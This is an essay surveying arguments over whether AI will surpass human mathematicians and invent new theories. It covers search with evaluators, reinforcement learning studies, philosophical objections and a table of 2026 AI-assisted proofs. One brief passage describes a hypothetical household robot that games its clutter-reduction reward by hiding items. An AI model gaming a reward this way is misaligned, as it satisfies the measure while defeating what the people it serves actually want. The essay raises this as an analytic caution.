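To use AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a procedure that runs and scores any candidate program. AlphaEvolve shows a language model some of the best programs so far, along with their scores, and the model proposes changes to the code. The evaluator scores the changed programs, and those that do well join the pool from which AlphaEvolve draws its next examples. The loop repeats without a person having to judge each candidate. DeBardeleben reports that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Volker Strassen's method in that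 setting in 56 years.

To see why selection helps so much, suppose a better program needs ten changes, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of appearing in a given attempt. The chance of getting all ten at once is one in 10^20. If each change raises the score by itself, the system can keep each one as it finds it and collect all ten in about 1,000 attempts. This works only if the evaluator gives partial credit. Lean accepts or rejects a complete proof, so developers often have their systems break a theorem into smaller statements that Lean can check separately.

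The degree–diameter problem is to find the largest possible network in which each point has a limited number of links and is within a few steps of every other point. It suits this kind of search because a computer can check any candidate exactly. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, across 80 of the 126 cases in a public table. The table can't show how many are due to AI, but the burst coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search.

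A search can also run out of new ideas before it runs out of computing power, and a verifier can only pick from the ideas the search proposes. DeBardeleben describes work by Pal and colleagues, who ran an idea-generating system for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts stopped moving further from its starting point, although it kept finding new links among them.

### Self-play and reinforcement learning

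Search alone doesn't change the model, so solving one problem doesn't make the next one easier. Reinforcement learning can turn the results of a search into lasting skill.

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, started with only the rules of Go. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search looked ahead from them to find better ones. Training then adjusted the network to favour the moves the search had chosen, so the next search began with a stronger network. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which DeepMind's David Silver recalled that over 40 days the system rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study. The system could surpass human play because it kept generating new games to learn from, each generation better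 than the last.

Self-play also provides a steady supply of useful feedback, because the player's opponent is always equally strong and one of them wins every game. A language model practising on hard mathematics is not guaranteed useful feedback, which is partly why people dispute what reinforcement learning adds.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models did better with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

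An imaginary test with just two problems shows how this can happen:

| Model | Chance of solving A per attempt | Chance of solving B per attempt | Average score, one attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | almost 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on problem A, but at the cost of its occasional success on problem B.

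A base model might have reached some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked its reasoning on some of the hardest problems. They found at least one sound solution to most of these problems, and concluded that current training of this kind brings out reasoning the base model already has. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did add new abilities.

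Whether a model "already has" an ability is a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, which is why they tested only practical numbers. If training raised a model's chance of finding a proof from one in a million to one in ten, the model would need 100,000 times fewer attempts on average. That could decide whether anyone ever found the proof, even if some would say the training had only brought out an existing ability. A system would surpass people if its rare successes included some that no person has had.

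Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training may stall. A common method has the model attempt each problem several times, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Training then strengthens or weakens each attempt in proportion to its "advantage":

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

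A tiny number added to the denominator prevents division by zero. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the reward on problems slightly too hard for it, even though it could improve most by learning to solve them.

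Cai and colleagues identified problems that a model failed to solve in 256 attempts, or solved only after many, and showed it a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty of them. They then resumed reinforcement learning, and repeated the process three times. Across five small models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. They also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve. The 2025 result therefore looks more like a weakness of particular training methods than a fixed limit.

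Even so, if a method needs a teacher, it is unclear what would teach the strongest model. In AlphaGo Zero, the program's own search served as the teacher. In mathematics, a system could work up from easier problems, and Skuse reports that Arora told his audience there is growing evidence that AI can write good practice problems itself. Yang (2026) found in *Continually Self-Improving AI* that a model could improve its own pretraining by generating extra text from a fixed stock of human writing, without learning from a stronger model. Yang describes the work as a small step, and it did not test whether such a model could surpass the best human experts.

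### Breadth, speed and copies

A system can do something that no specialist can without beating any of them at their own speciality. Zhang and colleagues also proved a version of this. Suppose five experts each know one of five fields perfectly and guess among ten possible answers in the others. On a test covering all five fields, each expert scores 28%. A model that learns from all of them and always gives the most common answer scores 100%, because one expert in each field always gives the right answer while the others' guesses are spread across the ten options.

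The advantage could be larger when a problem needs several fields at once. A hundred specialities make 4,950 pairs, and few people master more than two or three specialities, but one model can read the literature of all hundred. In a talk published by Princeton University (2025), Arora argued that language models learn to combine abstract skills in new ways. This is Boden's combinational creativity on a very large scale. A thousand skills make about eight trillion combinations of five, far more than any training text could illustrate, so a model that handles most of them must be doing more than repeating examples.

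Copying an AI system increases the amount of work it can do. If a job divided neatly, a thousand copies that each worked ten times as fast as a person could do as much in a week as one person could in about 190 years. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI has already used as many as 10,000 agents on a single problem about fluid motion. But copies of one system share its blind spots. If there is a 50% chance that the system's approach cannot solve a problem, running it a million times will not raise its chance of success above 50%. A research community partly avoids this limit because its members disagree about what to try.

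Litt told Nature he was puzzled that AI was not already making big discoveries, given that it has superhuman knowledge of mathematics, reasons well and doesn't get tired or discouraged. AI has since made some, and DeBardeleben lists among them a disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Litt was therefore right to expect these advantages to lead to discoveries. But the models had broad knowledge and stamina before the big results came, which suggests that those two advantages were not enough by themselves.

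### What the view's best-known supporters rely on

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026. He ended his lecture at that month's International Congress of Mathematicians by suggesting that AI would become superhuman at mathematics in the next few years. Freiberger and Thomas (2026), in *ICM 2026*, report that he expected it to propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. He told the audience that some version of mathematics as it exists today would be lost, and that it was "ok to grieve that." He had little reason to welcome this prospect, since he most loves being the first to solve a hard problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

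Tsimerman bases his case for proofs on reinforcement learning with a verifier. In an interview before the congress, he said that AI might overtake people in mathematics sooner than in other fields because a language model connected to the proof checker Lean can experiment and learn by itself. For conjectures and definitions, he relies more on the failure of past predictions about what AI would never do. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he recalls people saying that AI could speak but would never do mathematics, and later that it could win contests but would never do research. That record is a good reason to distrust confident new predictions of this kind. But contest answers and research proofs can both be checked, while nobody has a quick test for a good definition. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI told the same publication that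 the evidence so far is consistent both with AI stalling before it reaches new theories and with it continuing to improve beyond that point.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues mainly from breadth, speed and copying. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, working at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. The system would also be able to write extremely good novels. Copying doesn't explain how to build the first such system, a question Amodei largely set aside to discuss what would follow. He also accepted that experiments take time and that some data do not exist yet, so he did not expect these systems to solve everything at once.

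In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI will become superhuman by learning mostly from its own experience. Their case relies almost entirely on reinforcement learning, a field Richard Sutton helped found. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge AI can gain from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). Future systems would act over long periods instead of in short conversations, and their rewards would depend on what happened in the world instead of on a person's opinion of their answers. At a 2025 forum in Heidelberg that Skuse attended, Silver predicted that everything humans have discovered would one day seem small compared with what such systems had learned.

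This would let reinforcement learning move beyond games and proofs, since the world provides many things to measure. A tutoring system could learn from its pupils' exam results, and a health assistant from its users' sleep and heart rate. But such measures rarely capture everything people want. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which might learn to hide things in the wrong cupboards. A faster system also wouldn't make pupils or patients respond any sooner.

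### From tasks with a verifier to tasks without one

The weakest step in the case is the move from proofs, programs and games to fields where nothing can check a result as reliably as Lean checks a proof. Suppose a system produces 4,000 scientific ideas, of which four are good, and a reviewer accepts every good idea and only 1% of the bad ones. The reviewer will accept the four good ideas and about 40 bad ones, so an accepted idea has only a 9% chance of being good. Few reviewers of new theories or novels are close to that reliable. Training on this reviewer's decisions would also reward the 40 bad ideas.

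One answer is that better AI will also be better at reviewing ideas. DeBardeleben takes this objection seriously, because choosing and checking ideas both involve reasoning, but points out that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement nobody has made. The automatic reviewers he describes also need much improvement. In one study, ranking hypotheses by a model's confidence worked better than asking a language model to judge them, but was still far from reliable, even though the hypotheses had already been published.

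Another answer is that judgement learned on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks. A model that has learned to look for holes in its own proofs may also look for holes in a biological argument. This is plausible, since one network does both. But success in mathematics is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because people have already done much of the work that makes mathematics checkable. Terence Tao said at the congress that the field has "very mature theories and textbooks" and that "that's what AI uses for its success" (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a proof checker cannot establish that a result is new or important, nor can it choose questions or develop concepts.

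In astronomy, a verifier that rewarded only accurate predictions would have taught an AI to prefer Ptolemy's model, which put the Earth at the centre, to Copernicus's. The Dwarkesh Podcast noted in its introduction to an interview with Tao that Copernicus's model, with its circular orbits around the sun, was the less accurate of the two. Copernicus published in 1543, and the sun-centred theory became clearly better only in 1609, when Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses. A fast enough AI might work through the intermediate theories in days, but it would need some reason to persist with an idea that was scoring badly. It would also need the planetary observations that Kepler used, which Tycho Brahe had spent decades collecting.

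## The case that AI will solve problems but not originate ideas

Many people who accept that AI has settled famous problems still doubt that it will invent theories. Before a problem is solved, someone has usually stated the question and defined its terms. Building a theory means inventing the concepts, principles or frameworks. On this view, AI could solve every listed open problem and still never produce anything like calculus or the theory of evolution.

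A sceptic might mean that today's methods don't lead to new theories, or that no computer could ever produce one. The first claim, even if true now, could be false next year. Ian Leslie, who writes the newsletter *The Ruffian*, complains that both sides are hard to refute because sceptics redefine reasoning whenever AI gets good at it, while enthusiasts answer every shortcoming with "not yet". It therefore helps to ask how much each argument would prove if its premises were true.

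### No objective to optimise

Training needs a score, such as the number of games won or proofs that Lean accepts. Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, asks in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) what the score would be for discovering calculus, genetics or quantum mechanics. He puts the question in machine learning terms: "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" A gradient shows how to adjust a model's numbers to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its output is.

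His best example comes from algebra. The school formula for quadratic equations uses only arithmetic and a square root, and similar but longer formulas exist for equations of the third and fourth degree. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula works for every equation of the fifth degree. A few years later, Évariste Galois studied the symmetries of an equation, meaning the ways of swapping its solutions that preserve the algebraic relations between them. He showed that their structure determines whether arithmetic and roots are enough to solve the equation, which explained Abel's result. Klainerman says mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Abel had already settled the question, so a machine rewarded for settling open questions would have earned no further reward for finding Galois's explanation.

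Coordinate geometry is an even harder case for a scoring system. When Descartes turned geometry into algebra, the method at first seemed to do little more than reprove old theorems. A system rewarded only for new theorems would have received almost no reward for inventing it, even though the method helped lead to calculus. Klainerman considers OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, the opposite case. He calls the solution technically impressive but says it teaches us little about real fluids.

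A score can reward a discovery without describing it, although Klainerman is right that nobody can write a loss function that describes an undiscovered theory, since that would require already having the theory. For example, Abel's theorem doesn't identify which fifth-degree equations have solutions that can be written using arithmetic and roots. The equation x⁵ − 2 = 0 has one, the fifth root of 2, whereas x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 has none. A system scored on sorting thousands of such equations would benefit greatly from something like Galois's idea, even if its designers had never thought of it. Similarly, human brains were able to invent calculus even though evolution never rewarded our ancestors for doing so.

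The harder problem is that the value of a new concept may become clear too late to reward it in training. Joseph Liouville published Galois's main paper only in 1846, fourteen years after Galois died, and mathematicians took decades more to see how much they could do with it. Developers could reward earlier signs of a good concept, such as shorter proofs across a whole subject, but a system might then learn to shorten proofs in ways that explain nothing.

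Klainerman grants that optimisation can produce unexpected abilities within a space that people have set up, but he says that those who predict an intelligence explosion must explain how optimisation could also produce new frameworks. That demand is reasonable, but it does not show that no explanation exists. His own prediction is also limited to "the foreseeable future", during which he expects fundamental advances in AI design to remain human work.

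### The leap to new axioms

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, tries to identify the mental step that language models lack. He starts from a sketch that Albert Einstein drew in a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. In the sketch, as Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) describe it in *The Socratic PAUSE*, scientists start from experience, at the bottom, and arrive at axioms, the basic principles of a theory. They use logic to derive particular statements from the axioms, then test those statements against experience. Einstein thought that no logical path led from experience to the axioms, so scientists had to make an intuitive jump.

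Zahavy identifies the jump with abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for inferring a hypothesis that would explain the evidence. Peirce used a bag of beans to show how abduction differs from deduction and induction. If every bean in the bag is white and a handful comes from the bag, you can deduce that the handful is white. If you draw several handfuls and they are all white, you might infer by induction that every bean in the bag is white. If you find some white beans on the table near the bag, you might infer by abduction that they came from it.

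That last inference is easy, and language models make similar ones all the time. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient, but denies that they can invent one that nobody has yet put into words.

Zahavy's test case is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He argues that induction could not have produced it because Newton's theory already fitted the data very well. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to being pushed matches the pull of gravity on it, which is why all bodies fall alike. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce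 prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce, and might have just added the planet. Zahavy argues that deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it starts from axioms and cannot supply them. He thinks a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly have derived the rest, and might even have caught the mistake that led Einstein and Marcel Grossmann to abandon nearly correct equations in 1913.

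Einstein's assumptions came from imagining physical situations. In 1907, he realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a lift accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects "fall" exactly as they do on Earth. He concluded that acceleration and gravity were equivalent. Zahavy attributes this conclusion to embodied simulation, in which a thinker imagines a physical sensation and reasons from it. He says that language models cannot do this because they have only manipulated symbols.

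The claim that Einstein had no error to guide him is only partly true. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while Einstein's special relativity (1905) allows nothing to travel faster than light, so the two theories conflicted even though Newton's predictions were excellent. *Einstein's Pathway to the Equivalence Principle 1905-1907* (Weinstein, 2012) recounts that Einstein first tried the most natural repair, extending special relativity to cover gravity. The result clashed with Galileo's law that all bodies fall at the same rate. Einstein later recalled that, in this attempt, a body's fall depended on its sideways speed.

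Einstein therefore did have an error signal, but it came from his own failed theory instead of Newton's. An AI that proposed theories and checked them against known facts could get the same kind of signal. Zahavy agrees that AI might detect the conflict between the older theories, but says that finding an error is different from knowing how to fix it. That is true, but it means the search would be very hard and have little guidance, which is a weaker objection than saying it would have none.

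*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) argues that special relativity required Einstein to abandon the existing framework, whereas language models recombine what they have learned. But abandoning an assumption can be a familiar method. Mathematicians had already developed new geometries by replacing Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. If a theory rests on 20 assumptions, there are about a million ways to choose which to keep, and a computer can easily list them all. The hard part is telling which choice deserves years of work and deciding what should replace the dropped assumptions.

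### Whether the leap needs a body

Replying to Zahavy, *Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) argues that bodily experience is not the only route to a new hypothesis. A good diagram, for example, can reveal a relationship that was hard to see in equations, and using it doesn't require a body, even though people with bodies invented it. Farmer is especially interested in cases where two fields have been studying the same structure under different names. He calls the inference that the structures are the same "identity abduction", and requires an exact statement of what corresponds to what, so that someone can check it.

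Farmer describes an AI model that was given a figure from a theory of gravitational waves. The model proposed, and then verified, that the central mathematical structure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass from the distorted images of galaxies. If this counts as abduction, it refutes the claim that a system without a body can never perform abduction. As Farmer says, one episode does not show that models do this reliably. The model also connected two existing theories, which is closer to Boden's combinational creativity than to inventing an axiom. But Einstein's principle may have been an equivalence of this kind too, between two sorts of mass that physicists had treated as separate.

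That last suggestion comes from Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, who offer Max Planck as a clearer counterexample. Physicists in the 1890s wanted to know how much energy a hot object gives off at each frequency of light. Classical physics let energy come in any amount, which implied that the total would be infinite. In 1900, Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of size

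E = hν

where ν is the frequency and h is a constant of nature. At high frequencies a single unit is larger than the heat available can usually supply, so little energy comes out and the total stays finite. When a unit is ten times the typical thermal energy, for example, the average energy is only about 0.05% of what classical physics predicts. Planck got there by counting the ways to divide energy among oscillators, without imagining any bodily sensation.

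Paras Balani and Subhrakanta Panda also say that the predicted infinity drove Planck to his proposal. Many historians disagree. Physicists began calling the infinity the "ultraviolet catastrophe" only about a decade later, and Planck was responding to new measurements that his earlier formula did not fit. He found a formula that matched them and then looked for a physical reason why it worked. Planck's work is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that new axioms need a body, but it does not show that a theory can come without help from data.

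Balani and Panda argue that a system needs errors that consume physical resources, rather than a body, to generate a new axiom. Larger errors must consume more, until the system can no longer sustain the old rule. A language model with fixed weights uses no more energy to give a wrong answer than a right one. But an error can change what a system does next without using more energy. A chess program drops a move when it finds that the move loses, even though considering a bad move uses no extra energy. Balani and Panda acknowledge that Planck's history contains no direct measurement of such resource use, and they have not tested whether making errors consume resources would help a machine form better hypotheses.

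They also cite Zheng-Xin's reply to Zahavy that Einstein's route to general relativity was not the only one. Richard Feynman later derived the same equations, largely by deduction, by treating gravity as a force carried by a massless particle. A machine might therefore be able to reach the theory without Einstein's jump. However, Feynman started from quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1907, and he knew which equations he hoped to find.

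Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of the jump, but he doesn't extend this claim to all AI. He proposes connecting language models to world models, which are simulated environments, such as DeepMind's Genie, where an AI can act and observe the results. For example, it could cut the cable of a simulated lift. He says the proposal is meant for the physical sciences and that mathematics would need a different form of simulation.

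The term "jump" covers several abilities. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) distinguishes between abandoning a default answer that breaks the stated constraints and proposing the constraints in the first place. Einstein had to do both. A model might be good at the first and poor at the second, so researchers who later test theory invention need to state which ability they are measuring.

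### The pull to the average

Another argument says that language models are unoriginal because they favour probable words. David Cropley, an engineering professor in Australia, gave it a mathematical form in *The Cat Sat on the xxx?* (2025). He starts from a standard definition on which a creative product must be both effective and novel, scores each from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two. In a language model, he argues, a more probable word is more effective but less novel. If a word's effectiveness is p, its novelty is 1 − p, so:

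creativity = p(1 − p)

A predictable word with p = 0.9 scores 0.09, and so does a surprising one with p = 0.1. The highest score is 0.25, at p = 0.5, because the formula p(1 − p) equals 0.25 − (p − 0.5)² and a square is never negative. Cropley places the limit at the boundary between everyday and professional creativity. *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity* (Dolan, 2025) reports this as the level of an amateur.

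The algebra is correct, but the ceiling comes entirely from the assumption that novelty equals one minus effectiveness, which the standard definition doesn't require. If an idea could score 0.9 on both, its creativity would be 0.81. A model's probability for a word also doesn't measure how well the word works. For example, Google estimated the chance that a human would choose AlphaGo's Move 37 at 0.0001. If p is that estimate, the formula gives the move a creativity of about 0.0001. If effectiveness meant helping to win the game, the score would be close to 1.

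The formula also doesn't extend from one word to a whole work. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-word story in which each word had a probability of 0.5, the value that scores highest in Cropley's formula. The probability of that exact story is about one in 10^301, so its creativity score is practically zero. Almost any long text would score the same, whether brilliant or dull. Rating a whole story sensibly requires judging its effectiveness separately from its probability, and then the limit of 0.25 no longer follows.

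Models can also write many drafts and keep revising the best ones. This works only if good drafts are not too rare and a person or program can recognise them. The main difficulty is therefore judging the drafts, which Cropley's formula does not account for.

In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), Cropley said that AI would need a new architecture to reach expert-level creativity, one that could produce ideas "not tied to past statistical patterns." The limit he describes therefore applies to a particular way of building AI. Reinforcement learning already makes AI less dependent on those patterns, because it rewards success instead of resemblance to human writing.

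Philipp Dubach's *The Impossible Backhand* gives a popular version of the argument, quoting the actor Ben Affleck, who said that AI writing "goes to the mean, to the average." Dubach adds that "probable" means "average" by definition. That is incorrect, because some of the chess models in *Transcendence* chose the most probable move and, by doing so, outplayed the players whose games they were trained on.

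Dubach has two better points. People who rate a model's answers during training tend to prefer ones that sound familiar, so the model learns to sound typical. And models trained on text that other models wrote gradually lose the rare and unusual material. Both effects could make AI writing blander even as AI reasoning improved. But developers can reduce both, because they choose what to reward and which texts to use.

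### What the written record leaves out

Klainerman also argues that language models learn from the wrong part of the process, because books and papers record ideas after someone has found the words for them and leave out how the ideas arose. Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Mozart wrote to his father about the opera *Idomeneo* that "the composing is finished, but not the writing out," so a model trained on his scores would learn only from what he wrote out afterward.

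Emmanuel Jeannot argues that a doctoral supervisor passes on a sense of which questions are worth asking and when to trust a result, and that nobody can write all of this down. A model that has read every paper in a field may still lack this judgment because it has never worked with the people who wrote them.

This is a good reason to expect that a model trained to imitate finished work will learn less about making discoveries than about presenting them. Some of the missing thinking survives in notebooks, letters and drafts, including the notebook in which Einstein and Grossmann worked on the equations of gravity. But much of it is permanently lost, and Klainerman says that the path to a discovery cannot be reconstructed.

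If so, people have the same problem. Galois could not watch Abel think, and most of those who later extended Galois's theory had only his writings and the work of other mathematicians. They learned to discover things partly by trying. AI can do some of this too, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. A research system could make its own attempts and learn from its failures, although useful feedback is much harder to get for a new theory than for a game.

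A model can also appear to discover something by repeating explanations from its training data. Balani and Panda note that a plausible hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that the model worked it out for itself. Repetition can't explain a hypothesis that nobody had written down and that later turns out to be true, although such a hypothesis might still combine old ideas or be a lucky guess.

### Objections that apply to any computer

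Ada Lovelace raised the oldest objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If this holds for every computer, better training will not enable AI to originate ideas.

Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He said machines often surprised him, mainly because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. This doesn't settle much, since dice can surprise people too. His other replies are stronger. He asked how anyone could be sure that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. He also proposed building machines that learn, and predicted that their teachers would often know very little about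 what was going on inside the machines.

Modern AI fits that prediction. Its developers write the training procedure, but they could not have ordered AlphaGo to play Move 37 because none of them knew that it was a good move. If the move originated with them because they built the system, then calculus originated with Newton's teachers. Settling who deserves the credit would not settle whether a machine could produce a theory that no person had thought of.

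The philosopher J. R. Lucas put forward a more technical objection in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two books that helped inspire Zahavy's paper. It uses Gödel's theorem to argue that human mathematicians can do something that no computer can:

1. Suppose that everything a mathematician can prove about arithmetic is also provable in some system F, which a computer could run.
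2. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that says, in effect, "F cannot prove this sentence." If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, F cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.
3. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that F cannot, and is not equivalent to F after all.

The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that the third step concludes more than Gödel's reasoning shows. The reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. This would be hard to know about a system complicated enough to match a human mind. Even experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic before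 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Real mathematicians also make mistakes and hold inconsistent beliefs, and the argument doesn't rule out a computer that does the same.

Penrose tried to repair this in 1994 with a version that relies on mathematicians knowing that their own methods are sound. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a computer. Most logicians and philosophers who have studied Penrose's argument reject it.

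Even if Lucas and Penrose were right that a computer cannot recognise every truth an ideal mathematician can, this would have little bearing on whether it can originate ideas. A machine could invent a theory as important as Galois's and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence.

Klainerman makes a similar but less formal objection. He thinks that the human mind can notice when it is trapped within a set of assumptions and find a way out, and that taste, intuition and wisdom do not appear reducible to algorithms. He accepts that people's views on whether a machine could have these qualities seem to depend on whether they think physical processes in the brain can fully explain the mind. If he is right about the mind, computers would lack something that people have, but they could still originate theories if there were another way to find them. AlphaGo, for example, changed how people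 play Go without needing a human feel for the game.

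## How AI compares with the best mathematicians

Most people who doubt that AI can invent theories still accept that it can solve hard problems posed by others. This ability is recent. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in January 2026 AI was still settling minor Erdős problems, one of which turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the end of November, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

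Public sources document fairly well what people contributed to each result, but they give much less information about how often the systems failed and how much the successes cost.

### The results of 2026

| Date | Result | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample | Nine mathematicians checked and explained it |
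| July | The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample | Levent Alpöge worked with the model and announced the result |
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid | A large swarm of OpenAI agents produced the proof | In dispute |
| 6 October | Solutions or progress on 372 problems | An internal OpenAI model wrote 722 manuscripts | People supplied about 4,000 problems |
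| 18 October | The local smoothing conjecture is true | OpenAI's models found the proof | Mathematicians had posed the problem in 1991 |
| Early November | The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is true | A system running an unreleased Anthropic model found the proof | Experts worked through the proof and understood it |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Claude supplied the decisive idea | Alpöge steered the search |
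| 20 November | The Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an outside force | AI gave heavy assistance | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge wrote the proof with it |
| 24 November | The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 | An OpenAI model produced the proof | Outside researchers re-proved half of it |

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum cannot grow appreciably faster than n, meaning that it eventually stays below any fixed power of n above the first, such as n^1.001. OpenAI's model disproved this by finding ever larger arrangements in which the number of pairs exceeds one such power. It used algebraic number theory, which specialists in this kind of problem did not usually use, according to the mathematician Yang-Hui He in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The mathematician Will Sawin then found a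 better proof.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map changes volume near a point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Claude Fable 5 found a map in three dimensions that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. Checking such a counterexample is far easier than finding it, and researchers verified this one within a day. But Liu points out that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

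The autumn results were deeper. OpenAI says in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October, and that the proof was formalized in Lean a day later. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little room you need to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

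The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is, roughly, that a quantum computer cannot usually answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the start-up Physical Superintelligence obtained a proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, confirmed that human experts had understood the argument.

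The school method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes the proof that it is 2.25, which combines a faster method with an argument that no method can do better. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the faster method would take a billion steps, compared with a trillion for the school method.

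The unit distance and matrix multiplication results both went against what many experts expected. This is some evidence that the systems did more than fill in arguments specialists had already sketched, because specialists rarely sketch proofs of claims they think are false.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

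Leonhard Euler had shown that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime number, so the function contains information about the primes. The sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

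The position of the zeros determines how far the primes can stray from their expected number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error for any x above 2,657 is less than

√x × ln x ÷ 8π

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million, this comes to about 550. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains, and the proof confirms all of them at once.

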